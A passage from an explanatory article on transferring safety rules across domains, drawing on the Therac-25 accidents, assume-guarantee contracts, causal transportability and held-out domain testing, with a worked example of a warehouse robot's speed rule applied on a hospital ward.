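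On the Therac-20, independent circuits and mechanical interlocks protected the patient from such errors. AECL left out many of these on the Therac-25 and relied on software checks. Nobody at the company seems to have written the software's dependence on the hardware as a contract, but in hindsight it would look like this:

| Part of the contract | Therac-20 | Therac-25 |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption: hardware that doesn't depend on the software blocks the beam if the set-up is wrong | True | False |
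| Guarantee: a software error does not expose the patient to a dangerous beam | Kept, despite errors in the software | No longer supported |

In March 1986, the operator of a radiation therapy machine in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-rays by mistake and changed it to "e" for electrons. The screen showed the settings as verified. The machine then shut down with an unexplained error message and showed that the patient had received too little radiation, so she resumed the treatment. The prescribed dose was 180 rads, but later simulations suggested that the patient had received 16,500 to 25,000. He died of complications five months later.

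The Therac-20 contained the same software error, but its interlocks had prevented injuries. Nobody recognised the error there until after the Therac-25 accidents. The Therac-20's good record was therefore evidence about the software and interlocks together, and AECL could not use it to judge the software alone.

A contract helps only if somebody knows what to put in it, and the interlocks had hidden the software's errors. STPA's rule about safeguards would have required analysts to list "turns on the beam while the turntable is in the wrong position" as unsafe even for the Therac-20. They could then have recorded the interlock as the reason this action had never injured anyone.

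AECL carried out a safety analysis in March 1983, but it apparently did not consider software errors. It put the probability that the computer would select the wrong energy at one in 100 billion, without giving a reason. According to *Safety analysis of the Therac-25*, an inspection of two critical software functions found no errors but could not give much confidence in such complex code, so AECL later added hardware interlocks that did not depend on the computer. These interlocks made the old assumption in the contract true again.

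The wording of the assumption also matters. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective written 30 years later, Leveson warns that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A machine with such a backup would fit the description "the machine has an interlock", but would lack the independent protection that the old software relied on.

### What contracts can and can't answer

Leveson and Turner (1993), in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*, reject the idea that reused software is safe because people have used it for a long time. They write that "safety is a quality of the system in which the software is used". On this view, it makes little sense to call a robot's rule or component safe in itself and move it to another domain on that basis.

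Manjunath, Kranz and colleagues also argue, in *Taxonomy for Early Safety Analysis of Human-Robot Interaction*, that certifying a modern factory robot's hardware does not cover the hazards that come from the layout, the task and the people around it.

Contracts answer part of this objection because they specify what a component needs from its surroundings, rather than certifying it as safe by itself. Engineers still have to prove that the whole system is safe. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes this a formal condition. A contract between several robots certifies safety only if their obligations together ensure the group's safety goal. For example, two robots may each be required to stay half a metre from a patient. If they approach from opposite sides, both could meet that requirement and still block the patient's exit.

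Proving that a whole system is safe remains difficult. *Safe-ROS* (2025) describes an independent safety system that supervises a robot's unverified control software. Its developers tested it on a robot that inspects nuclear sites, with one requirement, that the robot stop when too close to an obstacle. They suggest the same design could work in aerospace and mining, but acknowledge that they have not formally shown how it makes the whole robot safe.

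Leveson and Turner also point out that most accidents with complex technology have several causes. At Tyler, the video link to the treatment room was unplugged and the intercom was broken, so the operator could not tell that the patient was in pain. A contract for the interlock would not have covered either fault. Leveson and Turner recommend recording the reasons for design decisions so that nobody undoes them by accident, and this is probably the best argument for contracts. If AECL's engineers had known what the interlocks were protecting against, they would have had a reason to keep them.

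### Which causal links stay the same

A list of assumptions shows what might change, but not how much the risk will change. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, work out when researchers can apply the result of an experiment in one population to another. They call this transportability. In their example, researchers measure a treatment's effect in Los Angeles and want to predict it in New York, where people are older on average. If the effect at each age is the same in both cities, the prediction is:

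P*(y | do(x)) = Σ P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), added up over all values of z

P refers to the experiment's population and P* to the new one. x is the treatment, y is the outcome and z is the age group. The expression do(x) means the researchers impose the treatment instead of observing who gets it. They weight the effect for each age group in Los Angeles by that group's share of New York's population.

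For a robot, x could be a contact at a certain speed and y an injury. Suppose, with invented numbers, that such a contact injures 1 per cent of adults and 5 per cent of children. If 30 per cent of the contacts in a home involve children, the risk per contact is:

0.7 × 1% + 0.3 × 5% = 2.2%

A company that copied the 1 per cent from its factory would underestimate the risk by more than half. The formula corrects this only if the company knows the 5 per cent figure for children, which it cannot get from its factory data because they contain no children. If the true figure for children were 20 per cent, the factory records would look the same, but the risk at home would be 6.7 per cent. The company could not find out which figure is right even by recording a million more contacts with adult workers. It would need other data, for example from crash tests with child dummies.

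The formula also assumes that a contact is equally dangerous for an adult in both places. If the factory has rubber mats and the home has a stone floor, a fall at home may do more damage, and then even the 1 per cent figure for adults does not carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim represent such differences in a "selection diagram", in which arrows run from causes to effects. An extra arrow marks each mechanism that might differ between the two populations. Leaving out an extra arrow means claiming that the mechanism is the same in both, and that claim needs to be justified.

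The choice of z matters too. Suppose the factory's robot records people's height instead of their age. Almost everyone below 1.2 metres in the factory is a kneeling adult, so the measured risk for short people is also 1 per cent. At home, most people of that height are children. The formula would still predict a risk of 1 per cent, even with the correct share of short people in the home. Pearl and Bareinboim show the same problem with language skills as a stand-in for age.

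The contact itself can also change z, for instance if z is whether the person falls over. The company then needs to know how often people in the home fall when the robot touches them, not just how often they fall in general.

Pearl and Bareinboim conclude that data alone can't determine whether a result transfers, because the same data can fit different causal explanations. If every mechanism might differ between domains, nothing transfers. They acknowledge that their method requires a lot of prior knowledge. A robot's developers can use the method to work out which numbers to measure again, but only if they already have good reasons to believe that the other causal links stay the same.

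### What a pass in held-out domains proves

Developers can test those reasons by trying the rule in domains that they did not use to develop it. Suppose the rule fails in a share p of all domains, and the developers pick k domains at random and independently. The probability that the rule passes in all of them is (1 − p)ᵏ. To get an upper bound on p with 95 per cent confidence, we set this probability to 5 per cent:

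p = 1 − 0.05^(1/k)

| Domains passed, with no failures | The rule may still fail in up to |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% of domains |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |

A rule that fails in 45 per cent of domains still has about a 5 per cent chance of passing in five chosen at random. Five successful moves to new domains, though impressive for a robot, are therefore weak evidence by themselves that the sixth will go well.

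Even these figures are too optimistic, because nobody picks domains at random. There is no complete list to choose from, and companies start with places that resemble the ones they know. Ten warehouses with trained staff, flat floors and the same brand of robot are closer to one domain than to ten. A good average can also include a failure, as with the learned collision filter that helped most unfamiliar robots but made one collide more often.

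The Therac-25 shows how much an assumption of independence can distort a safety figure. AECL claimed that changes to a set of switches had made the machine safer by five orders of magnitude, then used that figure as evidence that a patient's burn could not have come from the machine. Leveson suggests that the company may have reached the figure by multiplying the failure probabilities of several safeguards as if they were independent.

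The argument that a rule transfers therefore has to rest largely on the mechanism behind the rule. Engineers can work out from physics, without sampling 59 domains, that a robot braking at a given rate needs four times the distance to stop at twice the speed. But they do need to test facts about people, floors and habits, and they learn most from domains that differ in the facts they assumed were irrelevant. For example, if a rule supposedly doesn't depend on people stepping aside, one test where people can't step aside is more informative than tests in nine more warehouses.

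### "Slow down near people" on a hospital ward

Suppose a company wants to use its warehouse robot to deliver medicines on a ward. *A State Based Dispatch Controller for Hospital Delivery Robots* (2026) describes robots that carry materials between wards, laboratories, pharmacies and sterile services. Even a self-driving robot may need staff to load it, confirm receipt and help if it gets stuck. In a warehouse, the robot can treat a nearby person as an interruption, but on a ward people have to come close for the delivery to succeed.

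The STPA categories produce at least five situations in which the rule could lead to harm:

| What the robot does | When it is unsafe on the ward |
|---|---|
| Does not slow down | A patient is lying on the floor, below the sensor's view |
| Slows down | An emergency team is right behind it in a narrow corridor |
| Slows down too late | The person ahead uses a walking frame and can't step aside |
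| Speeds up too soon | A patient has gone behind a bed curtain and comes out again |
| Stays slow for too long | Somebody is always nearby, and an urgent medicine arrives late |

From these situations, the company can list what the warehouse rule assumes: the sensors detect everyone, people can step aside, a light bump doesn't knock them over, and a slow robot isn't in anyone's way. None of these assumptions holds reliably on a ward. Written as a contract, the rule might guarantee that any contact happens below a certain speed, provided that the robot detects people from far enough away and they walk no faster than a stated speed. The hospital then has to check both conditions, for example by measuring how far the robot can see past beds and curtains.

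The rule rests mainly on the fact that a slower impact does less damage. In both places, the energy of a collision depends on the square of the speed at which the robot and the person approach each other. If the robot slows from 1 to 0.5 m/s near someone standing still, the energy falls by 75 per cent. If a nurse is walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, the same slowdown reduces the closing speed only from 2.6 to 2.1 m/s and the energy by about 35 per cent.

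The same impact will do more damage on a ward than in a warehouse, because patients are frailer than warehouse workers. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a slow contact injures staff 0.5 per cent of the time and patients 4 per cent of the time, and that 40 per cent of contacts on the ward involve patients. The risk per contact is then 1.9 per cent, nearly four times the risk for staff alone. Warehouse data can supply the figure for staff, if the contacts are otherwise alike, but not the figure for patients.

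Slowing down also affects how often contacts happen. At 1 m/s the robot spends one minute in a 60-metre corridor, and at 0.5 m/s it spends two. If people bump into it at a constant rate per minute, it will have twice as many contacts at the lower speed. Slowing down then reduces injuries only if it more than halves the risk of injury per contact. The robot's speed may hardly matter for someone who trips over it from behind, so the company should count trips and collisions separately.

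For the final step, the company could test the rule in three places it didn't use to develop it. A care-home corridor would test what happens when people can't step aside, a school corridor what happens when they run, and an emergency department whether the robot gets out of the way. The first trials should use dummies or trained staff in place of patients and children. Even if the three places were a random sample, the rule could pass in all of them and still fail in up to 63 per cent of domains, so the ward itself needs a supervised trial. If the robot blocks the emergency team, the company has to add a rule for clearing the corridor, because a lower speed limit won't help. If the robot only brakes too late for people with walking frames, the company can keep the rule and make the robot brake earlier.
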